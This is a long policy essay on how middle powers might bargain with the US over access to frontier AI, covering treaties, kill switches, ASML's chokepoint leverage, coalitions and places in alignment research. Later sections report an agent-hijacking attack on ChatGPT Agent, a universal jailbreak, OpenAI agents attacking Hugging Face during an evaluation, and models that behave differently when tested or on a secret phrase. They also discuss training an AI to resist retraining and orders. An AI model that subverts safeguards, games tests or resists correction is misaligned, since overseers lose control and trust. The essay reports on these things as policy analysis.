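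Advocates of an independent capability can fairly point to this sequence, though Britain's weapons were not the only reason for it. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957, which frightened the US into valuing allied science. Britain was also lucky that it could spend twelve years catching up, because the physics did not change and a bomb doesn't become obsolete in a year. People such as William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, helped greatly by bringing home knowledge that Congress could not take back, so an ally that joins an American AI project would be wise to send engineers as well as money.

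### Treaties, local assets and suppliers

A public treaty would be harder to forget than the Quebec Agreement, and Congress would know if it was breaking one. But under American law a later act of Congress overrides a treaty inside the US, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. No court could force the US to restore a partner's access to its AI after cutting it off.

Congress could still make a repeat of the June 2026 shutdown less likely by passing a statute that requires, say, 90 days' notice before the Commerce Department restricts an ally's access, with an exception for emergencies. The statute could also require any emergency order to apply to American customers as well. Misusing the exception would then be expensive for the US for the same reason the June shutdown was. The American army and intelligence services would presumably keep their access in any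 case, so the rule would protect commercial users best.

Assets under local control depend less on American goodwill. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this calms the states that fear it. He suggests this is why European powers that gained territory were traditionally expected to let their rivals gain some too. The equivalent for AI would be to place chips, and ideally model weights, in allied countries.

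The terms of the June order are a warning, since a licence requirement for re-exports and transfers within a country would also cover copies already abroad. The host could ignore American law and keep running the model it had, but it would get no more updates and probably no more chips. The model would keep working but fall steadily further behind, like open weights after a ban.

Seizing the data centres would hardly deter Washington either. Europe has so little of the world's AI compute that a US on the verge of a decisive lead could do without the data centres it has there. Forethought also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies in return for access guarantees. In a dispute, those investments could instead give Washington leverage, because the shares would be in American companies and it could freeze them.

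Continuing US dependence on allied suppliers is more promising, because the US would lose supplies every month that it broke its promise. In a chips-for-access bargain, allies deliver the machines and components for advanced chips only as long as the US keeps its AI open to them. Europe 2031 assumes that the world's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year. If the American stock would otherwise grow at that rate, a complete stop in deliveries would leave the US after one year with 45 per cent of the compute it would have had, and after two years with 21 per cent.

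That penalty would be severe but slow to take effect. The existing chips would keep working, and if superintelligence was only months away, Washington might decide it could wait. Superintelligence might then design replacements for the allied suppliers' machines, although somebody would still have to build the factories. The threat also has to be credible. The suppliers would lose their best customer under an embargo, so Forethought argues that they must be ready to sell to China instead. It concedes that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

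### The power to switch off data centres

Forethought would deter a late betrayal with kill switches like those in MacAskill's plan, which would let the allies destroy American data centres if the US withdrew their access to frontier AI. Alternatively, the data centres could be placed where others can easily attack them, for instance in orbit. Either way, the US would lose its superintelligence if it broke the deal, so it would have little to gain from doing so.

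The events of June show how hard it would be to define the trigger. On 12 June the US withdrew access from all its allies at once. A switch that fired automatically would have destroyed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment over a dispute about a jailbreak that the parties settled in 18 days. But if the allies had to deliberate first, a government planning a real betrayal could call it a short security pause and disable the switches while they deliberated. It would be safer for the allies to slow the data centres down first and destroy them only after months of exclusion.

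A kill switch also creates a reason to act early. Fearon compares states that gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. The US would want to remove the switches before a dispute, and allies who suspected this would want to use them before they stopped working. In Powell's version, suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and attacking rather than being attacked raises a side's chance of winning by 2f. No peaceful division is stable if 2f(1 − d) > d. For example, if fighting destroyed 20 per cent of the stakes, peace would break down when striking first improved a side's chances by more than 25 percentage points. Kill switches could easily give a larger advantage than that, but the destruction would also be enormous, which helps to restrain both sides.

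A simpler objection is that the switch works only if the allies know where all the important data centres are and no copy of the model is running elsewhere. A superintelligence that served the US faithfully would be well placed to help it hide both data centres and copies.

### A superintelligence that refuses

As a last safeguard, Forethought proposes building the promise into the AI. Developers would train superintelligence to refuse to help the US, or anyone else, subjugate middle powers. It would not attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, even if the president ordered it to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* mentions the same idea and calls it a strong antidote to a decisive advantage.

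On an optimistic view, the US would give up very little. It could still defend itself and become as rich as it liked, and would lose only the option of conquering other countries, which it doesn't want to do. In return it would get allied cooperation and have less to fear from sabotage of its data centres. The allies might fall far behind economically but still be free and, by today's standards, rich. A more ambitious version would also train the AI to guarantee them equal access.

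It is hard to say what the AI should refuse, though. An invasion is a clear case, but a trade embargo, a hostile takeover of a country's largest employer and a very persuasive election campaign are not. If the rule is narrow, the US can dominate an ally by means the rule doesn't cover, but if it is broad, the AI may block ordinary American policy, which no Congress would accept.

Verification is a greater obstacle. The allies would have to confirm that the developer had trained the model as agreed, that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that the US uses it in its army and ministries, with no second model in reserve. A model could pass every test and still behave differently when given a secret phrase. Inspectors could rule out some of this if they had access to the training run and the weights, but Washington would have to let foreigners see its most valuable secret.

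Even a perfect inspection would show only what the AI was like that day. The US could later retrain the AI, replace it with a stronger one, switch it off or change the law. For the promise to bind, the AI and whatever protects it would have to withstand all of these. Forethought concludes that checking this is more like predicting who would win a civil war than verifying a technical property.

Many safety researchers are trying to avoid creating an AI that resists retraining. If its values turned out slightly wrong, nobody could correct them, and the US would have handed permanent military and political power to a machine to reassure its allies. Forethought admits that this could seem insane to Americans. But the easier the AI is to correct, the less its refusal protects anyone from the people who control it. Letting the US and several allies retrain it only together, as in MacAskill's scheme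 for splitting the key to the weights, would partly address this, but one of them could still train another model in secret.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also suggests that better lie detection might let leaders prove they meant to honour a treaty. This would help with hidden intentions but do little about the commitment problem, since a sincere president may be out of office when the promise falls due.

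Forethought expects that governments would, at best, gradually hand control to AI that refuses to crush other countries, with no clear point after which people could not take it back. The allies' influence over this process shrinks as the US pulls ahead, so Forethought advises them to start pressing now. They could ask to see the rules of behaviour for the powerful models the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. A determined administration could get round such rules, but it would first have to retrain or replace the models that refused to break them. That takes time and the cooperation of quite a few engineers, some of whom might warn the allies.

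## What can a middle power bargain with?

Allies can press for such rules only if Washington would lose something by ignoring them. Middle powers do own things that the US wants, from chip-making machines to military bases, but owning something valuable doesn't by itself give a country influence over the buyer. Four questions help to judge each asset:

- How hard would it be for the US to replace?
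- How soon would withholding it hurt?
- What would withholding it cost the owner?
- Will it still matter as AI improves?

The most sophisticated technology doesn't always do best on these tests. The Brussels think tank Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) describes a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets because the company was moving know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia makes in Hamburg but packages in Dongguan. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. Carmakers couldn't replace the chips quickly, and withholding them did China little harm.

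### ASML's lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chipmakers use ASML's machines for roughly 90 per cent of the world's semiconductors, according to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025). The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Factories make somewhat older chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan make the best DUV machines.

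Replacing ASML would be extremely hard. Its machines use light to print patterns on silicon. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by a former policy lead at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that producing this light requires a laser to hit droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heat them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps the patterns onto the silicon instead, but it hasn't found stamps that last.

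An embargo on new machines would hurt slowly, since existing chip factories would keep running. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would be harsher. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields at Chinese factories using ASML's DUV machines would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if servicing stopped. If EUV factories in Taiwan are similar, the US would have a year or so to respond before its supply of new AI chips fell sharply.

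The main weakness of this leverage is that using it is costly for the owner. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). ASML's largest customer is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips that American companies design. To deny American AI companies those chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying chip factories in Taiwan and probably South Korea, which are middle powers too.

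ASML's position should last for some years. It produces about 70 EUV machines a year and can't keep up with demand, so the growth of AI is currently making the company more important. Superintelligence might eventually design a substitute for these machines, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns that further export restrictions would speed up China's work on one.

### How much influence did ASML give the Dutch?

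The Netherlands has already negotiated with Washington over ASML, but the talks were about exports to China, not access to AI. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of American chip-making equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch imposed controls on the most advanced DUV machines that June. In October 2023 the US claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML machines as well.

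The Dutch appear to have done fairly well. A US official called the restrictions on American firms a "down payment" to bring allies along. Dutch licences let ASML continue some shipments until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both countries and concluded that the governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans found out about the surge in shipments. Washington could have imposed its own rules from the start, an option that one official called a "pistol on the table", but it held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former US officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

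The interviews are the best direct evidence on the question, although former officials may not want to recall fearing the Netherlands, and the Dutch never tested them with a threat. Dylan draws three conditions from the interviews for an asset to give its owner leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace the asset easily, it must lose more than the owner does, and the owner must be able to withstand escalation for long enough. ASML clearly meets only the first condition.

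### Why a chokepoint is also a target

ASML depends on the US for technology as well as sales. Its subsidiary in San Diego builds the EUV light source, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets the US control goods from other countries if they rely on American technology or software. If the Dutch stopped deliveries of ASML's machines, the US could respond by withholding the parts needed to build them.

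The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by giving the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling to and servicing Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States would extend its own rule to any machine with even one American component. ASML's finance chief expects a full servicing ban to cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China has threatened heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to violate one country's law to obey the other's. According to guywj's *The Limits of Leverage*, owning ASML has arguably led to the Dutch being pushed around more.

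The American ultimatum over ASML in Europe 2031 is an extreme case of this. Critics object that the scenario turns Europe's strongest bargaining asset into a liability because it assumes AI is a race with one winner. If several powers had useful AI and none won outright, they would all need ASML, and Europe could bargain with each.

The record of 2022 to 2024 supports the scenario's account of American pressure on ASML, but capturing the company would be much harder than coercing it. A new American owner would still need Zeiss's mirrors, thousands of other suppliers and engineers whose skills ASML can't write down. Washington also has a selfish reason for restraint. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report, considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds research American AI hardware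 relies on. She finds that cooperation on lithography would probably benefit the US in all four of the AI futures she examines. The Dutch may get further by explaining how pressure on ASML damages America's chip supply than by threatening to damage that supply themselves.

### Other links in the chip supply chain

Germany has two chokepoints inside ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* adds the Belgian research centre imec and the Dutch firm Besi, which is strong in a precise method of joining chips. It recommends investing in such technologies before the next bottleneck forms. These suppliers share ASML's weakness, because they earn their living by selling to the factories they would have to cut off.

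Taiwan could hurt the US fastest, since halting its factories would stop deliveries of new AI chips almost at once. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it could hardly survive cutting off the US. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, but the US has an alternative in Micron, an American company, and South Korea also needs American protection.

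A supply chokepoint can lose some of its bargaining value the first time a country uses it. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in chip lithography. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and Korean companies hurried to find other suppliers.

According to *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026), Fouquet himself thinks that no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct outcomes through chip allocation alone.

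### Power, factories, money and military support

A middle power also has assets outside the chip industry, and several of them are easier to offer than to withhold.

| Asset | Hard to replace? | How soon would withholding hurt? | Cost to the owner | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines and servicing | Extremely | After a year or more | Very high | Probably for years |
| Taiwanese chip factories | Extremely | Almost at once | Ruinous | Until enough factories exist elsewhere |
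| Korean memory | Very | Within months | Very high | Until others expand |
| Japanese chip materials | Fairly | Within months | High | Until buyers find alternatives |
| Sites and electricity | Partly | Slowly before construction, at once afterwards | Low before construction, high afterwards | While power is scarce |
| Market access | Less when compute is scarce | Within months | High if it needs the AI | Uncertain |
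| Factories and industrial data | Fairly | Slowly | High | Until the US can build its own |
| Investment | Easily | Slowly | Low | Until the money is spent |
| Diplomatic and military support | Partly | Depends on the crisis | High for most allies | Uncertain |

Sites and electricity give a host the most influence before anyone builds, though a developer that can't get a grid connection in Sweden may find one in Norway or the Gulf. A developer can't move a finished data centre. Forethought points out that AI companies may also want sites abroad to strengthen their position against their own government. This gives the host an ally in Washington, although the company would probably still obey an export order.

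Leicht argues that middle powers can bargain with manufacturing. He thinks AI will mostly multiply what a country can already produce, so the US would gain from allies whose factories could use it. Suppose China has 28 units of industrial capacity and the US has 16. To match China's output, American AI would have to raise productivity 1.75 times as much as Chinese AI. If allies contributed 12 units, equally good AI would be enough. This gives Germany and Japan something substantial to offer, but withholding factory output would hurt their own workers first. Industrial data is a weaker asset because a developer that has trained a model on it no longer needs the supplier's permission to benefit.

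Investment in return for access helps mainly before the money changes hands, and a popular AI company can easily find other investors.

Diplomatic and military support could matter more. The US would find some bases and intelligence partnerships very hard to replace, and Forethought argues that allies who support American foreign policy give Washington a reason to keep them strong. But most allies need American protection more than the US needs their help. According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the ASML talks. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes the Trump administration as increasingly tying Europe's military dependence to disputes over trade and technology. It also reports plans for large troop withdrawals, which would reduce this leverage by leaving Washington with less protection to withhold.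 AI may not quickly devalue Britain and France's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Forethought advises middle powers with this ability to keep it, since even a far stronger US would have to take it into account.

### Market access and regulation

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice, despite the EU commenter's fear that strict rules would drive AI developers out of Europe. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The leading signatories kept selling in Europe, and the US government, rather than a company's withdrawal, caused the worst interruption of the year.

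The commenter has therefore been wrong so far about a general exodus. This doesn't show that Europe can now demand what it likes, because much of the code's safety chapter resembles policies that the leading developers already had, so signing required relatively few changes. The Commission has also had its powers for only a few months, too short a time to learn how a company would react to a very large fine.

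Developers may still hold back some products. In 2024, before the AI Act's duties for such models applied, Meta withheld some models from Europe over what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Giambertoni finds that most of the compliance burden comes from the combination of data-protection law, industry-specific rules and national policies, not from the AI Act. A government that wants models to arrive sooner could simplify these rules and keep the safety requirements.

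Europe's market matters less to developers when compute is scarce. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote Europe 2031, makes this argument in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Suppose that at current prices Americans want 90 units of a developer's service and Europeans want 30. If the developer has enough capacity to serve both, losing Europe would remove 30 of its 120 units of sales, or a quarter. If it can supply only 100 units, it can still sell 90 of them to Americans, so it loses a tenth at most. If it can supply only 80, it can sell them all to Americans, although less competition among buyers might lower the price it could charge.

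Threatening to ban a model can secure access to it only if the developer wants the sale more than the country wants the model. The EU has more influence over Google, Microsoft and Amazon than over a company that sells only AI, because those three earn a great deal in Europe from advertising, software and shopping. CSIS describes one result of this commercial interest, Microsoft's promise to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to give the EU access to relevant data and code. European regulators could ask other suppliers for similar commitments, but a supplier could still lose in court.

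### Threatening to turn to China

Forethought's idea that suppliers should be ready to sell to China is part of a much more radical proposal that middle powers build a relationship with China, but stay on the American side if the US treats them well. Forethought argues that a middle power can't bargain with the US if it has no alternative, and that only China could offer frontier AI instead.

A rival offer can increase an ally's share of the benefits. In the earlier example, the US and an ally could produce benefits worth 100 together, while the US could secure 60 alone and the ally 15. If they split the surplus equally, the ally gets 27.5. A Chinese offer worth 25 to the ally would raise its share to 32.5. If the US could also secure only 50 after losing the ally to China, the ally's share would rise to 37.5.

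However, the ally may be unable to carry out the threat. ASML's machines need American parts, and Washington could forbid ASML from using those parts in machines for China. ASML might sell what it had in stock, but it would soon run out of EUV light sources, which it makes in San Diego.

China might also be no more reliable than the US. It used Nexperia's chips to force the Dutch to back down within weeks, and The Next Web (2026) describes it as ready to restrict supplies of minerals and magnets needed for chip-making equipment. A superintelligent China would have the same commitment problem as a superintelligent US, with weaker courts and no free elections to restrain it.

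The military risks are greater still. An ally that supplied China with advanced chips could lose American intelligence and protection, and it couldn't reverse China's gains if relations with Washington improved. The idea is close to absurd for Taiwan, which fears China more than any other country. Japan and South Korea would also be helping a powerful neighbour they have good reason to fear. The Netherlands is farther away, but it depends on NATO. Better chips for China would also make the race closer, which could leave both sides less willing to slow down for safety.

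These differences make it hard for allies to trust one another's commitments. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan agree to turn to China together. The Dutch know that Japan would be taking a much larger military risk and may back out. If Japan did, the Dutch would face American retaliation alone, so they have reason to make their own arrangement with Washington first, and the Japanese can foresee this.

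A milder threat is more believable. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the Dutch would gain influence overnight merely by signalling that their restrictions on China were conditional. It cites Canada's recent trade deal with Beijing as a sign that countries want more room to manoeuvre. The Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing in November 2026 and agreed to continue talks about export restrictions, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. The Dutch risk little by holding such talks and can easily end them. But "overnight" is optimistic, because the US could respond by imposing the restrictions itself.

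Europe may also want to use the same machines as leverage against China. *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban* (Tom's Hardware) describes a proposal to restrict ASML's sales if Beijing limits rare-earth exports. Europe can't convincingly threaten both to cut China off and to sell it more. China's open-weight models are probably the more useful fallback for access to AI, since a middle power can already run them without changing sides.

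### Alone or as a bloc?

The US government generally prefers to deal with one government at a time. EU law makes this easy for chip equipment because each member state controls its own exports. Schenk (2026) points out in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* that the Dutch government therefore has to make every decision about ASML, and face the retaliation, on its own.

A country that bargains alone can reach a deal quickly, and if it has something special to offer, it can get terms that suit it, as the UAE did for chips. A country without a chokepoint gets much less this way. It needs a bloc, but the members with chokepoints would bear most of the risk and may see little reason to accept it.

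The US also has a strong incentive to buy off individual members. For example, five countries might together win concessions worth 50, or 10 each. If the bloc collapses as soon as one leaves, Washington can offer one member 15, give the others nothing and save 35. Every member has reason to accept such an offer before another does. Europe 2031 describes a hypothetical system of tiers that favours a few selected allies and would work in much the same way.

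A bloc of middle powers is harder to break up when its members control different chokepoints than when they offer similar assets, provided they can endure the retaliation. If Norway, Sweden and Finland all refuse sites for data centres, the US has to buy off only one of them to give American companies somewhere to build. But if the Netherlands withholds chipmaking machines and Japan withholds photoresist, a deal with either country still leaves the US short of what the other supplies.

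Washington could also exploit the EU's voting rules. The EU's strongest trade weapon requires a qualified majority, which four member states can block if they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, Italy and two countries the size of Czechia would be enough. To avoid this problem, Europe 2031 proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The coalition might also mediate between the US and China. But a coalition without binding votes cannot stop a member from leaving.

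The MATCH Act is an early test of European solidarity. During the talks of 2023, according to IEP@BU, the largest member states cared more about their car industries than about the Dutch, and hoped to use ASML as a bargaining chip to save those industries. At a meeting on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands against the bill, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state agency. France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the bill harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. That is real progress, but supporting the Dutch at a meeting is far easier than sharing their losses.

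The Centre for Future Generations proposes to share those losses through a solidarity fund for companies harmed by export controls. It also wants the EU to agree in advance on which retaliatory measures it could take and what would trigger them. If ASML lost 14 to 15 per cent of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, full compensation would cost nearly €5 billion a year. That is about €260 per resident if the Netherlands paid alone, but about €10 per resident if the whole EU shared the cost.

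Bruegel doubts that Brussels could simply take over export decisions, because national intelligence services have the necessary information and national officials know the companies. It suggests that member states keep the final decision but share information and consult one another first. Under that arrangement, the Dutch could still make a separate deal with Washington, but their partners would probably hear about it in time to make a better offer.

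## What would a place in alignment research give a middle power?

A government with something to offer Washington could ask for a place in alignment research as well as models and money. The EU commenter also wanted European safety laboratories to have a seat in discussions of alignment. If alignment turns out to be hard, that seat may be the only part of the deal with any value. But "a seat" could mean anything from paying for university research to voting on whether a company trains its next model.

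| Level | What the holder learns | What it can decide | Known holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding outside research | What the researchers find | Which projects get money | Britain, Canada, Australia |
| Testing models before release | How a nearly finished model behaves in tests | Nothing, but it can warn the developer | The US and British institutes |
| Staff inside a developer | How the company trains, tests and uses its models | Nothing, but it may be able to publish | Private evaluators |
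| Joint research on unreleased models | Which alignment methods work, and how they fail | Part of the research agenda | Mostly private groups |
| A say over the model's written principles | What the developer wants the model to do, and why | Some of the wording | No foreign government |
| A vote on training or release | Whatever the voters need to know | Whether to go ahead | No foreign government |

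The written principles are documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how a model should behave and help shape its training. A vote has only been proposed, for example by MacAskill. At the levels outsiders have reached, they can learn a great deal but have almost no say in decisions.

### Testing by invitation

Britain has gone further than any other middle power. In November 2023 it founded what is now the AI Security Institute and staffed it with researchers who can test frontier models themselves, but their access depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign such agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two months later, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)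 described outside testers as experts whom OpenAI invites.

Government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, letting the testers control the computers that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says this work, and joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, made its products more secure.

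The British institute has had a similar effect on Anthropic. In September 2025 the company reported that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden topic, and that it had redesigned its safeguards in response. Such fixes are real improvements, but no developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of what the British institute found.

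### Paying for research

The UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. The institute lists Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Grant holders also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The first grants, announced in February 2026, gave about £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 per project. It is too early to judge the research.

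Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside the company. If they do, their combined spending will match the Alignment Project's entire first round roughly every month.

OpenAI supplies £5.6 million of the project's money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the total, and it goes to a fund run by the body that tests OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that this has made any test more lenient, but a government that wants others to trust its findings would do better to pay the full cost. Britain, Canada and Australia could replace OpenAI's contribution for less than £2 million each.

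### Access by law in Europe

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can examine models without an invitation. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law, or when the model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. This is the closest any middle power has to a vote on release, although it applies only to release in Europe.

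The EU's weakness is that its AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, whereas British testers often see a model weeks before launch. A developer may also use a model internally for months, and the most dangerous period could fall during that time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes much of AI's recent acceleration to systems that help build their successors. Companies can use AI this way without selling anything in the EU.

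A legal right to inspect a model is also of little use without people who know what to look for. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay and fund basic safety science, because their influence over standards depends on technical credibility. The EU could then combine its legal powers with the kind of voluntary early access that Britain has. Developers would have some reason to agree, since problems are cheaper to fix before a launch than after a formal investigation.

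### The network of institutes

Smaller countries can take part through an international network of government AI institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. The network helps its members agree on testing methods, which matters because small differences in how testers set up a test can change the result.

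But membership doesn't give a country access to frontier companies. For their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anybody could download. A British tester who learns something under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI can't simply tell a colleague in Nairobi. The network is still a good place to build expertise, and a country can join research on open models without needing anything from the US government.

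### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models that companies chose to show them. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

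Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic now has. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has reached the top tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

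Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove confidential information. The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A European ministry that reads the report therefore has to take most of METR's judgement on trust.

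OpenAI's scheme, announced in November, is narrower. It admits METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI put on its work.

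Critics find those limits severe. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

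### Could a foreign government send its own people?

Neither company has announced a place for a foreign government. The evaluators they have named are all companies or nonprofits, though a few have British origins. Apollo began in London, and Accenture's team comes from Faculty, a British firm. These origins don't give the British government a right to see what the evaluators learn.

Money isn't the obstacle, since a team of six would cost £3 million a year even at £500,000 a head. Anthropic has also said that it wants evaluators to be funded from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, so an ally could reasonably offer to pay for a team. That team might even be more independent than METR's staff. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors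 and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

A company would worry more about its secrets. Anthropic, for example, might fear that a French official would take home an idea useful to Mistral. An American laboratory would therefore be more wary of hosting staff from a government that also wants an independent model than staff from a country with no frontier developer and no plans to build one.

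Washington could also refuse. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees, so a British official working alongside them would presumably have lost access to the two models too. Britain's institute had helped test the safeguards, but the order made no exception for British users, so the goodwill earned by that research evidently had little influence on the department.

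An ally should therefore ask both the US government and the company to give its researchers access. A licence issued in advance could name the researchers and let them keep working through an emergency, perhaps in a secure building that nothing can leave. Washington might well agree to this more readily than to guaranteed access for a whole country, because it would have to trust only dozens of people, all of whom it had vetted. The ally should also keep its own tests, computing power and research teams at home, so that work can continue on open-weight models if the licence fails.

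*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would provide for embedded evaluators. If Congress takes this up, it will have to decide who may serve as an evaluator. Allies that want a place should lobby for it before the bill passes, since a law that reserved the role for Americans would be much harder to change once it passed.

### What is a seat worth?

The most immediate benefit is early warning. If British testers learn a month before release that a model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, hospitals have a month to prepare. This works only if the agreement lets the testers tell the people who need to act, at least in general terms. A government should secure this permission before it accepts any confidentiality clause.

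A warning is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Company staff can partly get round this by examining the training process and the model's behaviour in everyday internal use.

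A place in alignment research might also make the outcome safer for everybody. The potential gain is so large that even small contributions can be worthwhile. Suppose a disaster caused by misaligned AI would cost Britain one year's national income, about £3 trillion. Spending £27 million would then be justified by the benefit to Britain alone if it cut the chance of disaster by one in 110,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so this calculation can't prove that the money was well spent, but it does show how little the research would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost.

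However, this is mainly an argument for doing alignment research. If a team in Toronto finds a better way to train honest models and publishes it, Canada benefits whether or not Canadians work with OpenAI. A place at the company helps only when the research needs models or training data that the company keeps secret. That is probably true of a growing share of the most important questions, because the failures that worry researchers most may appear first in the strongest systems. Even so, this is a reason to pay for the place separately rather than accept worse terms on access or income in exchange for it.

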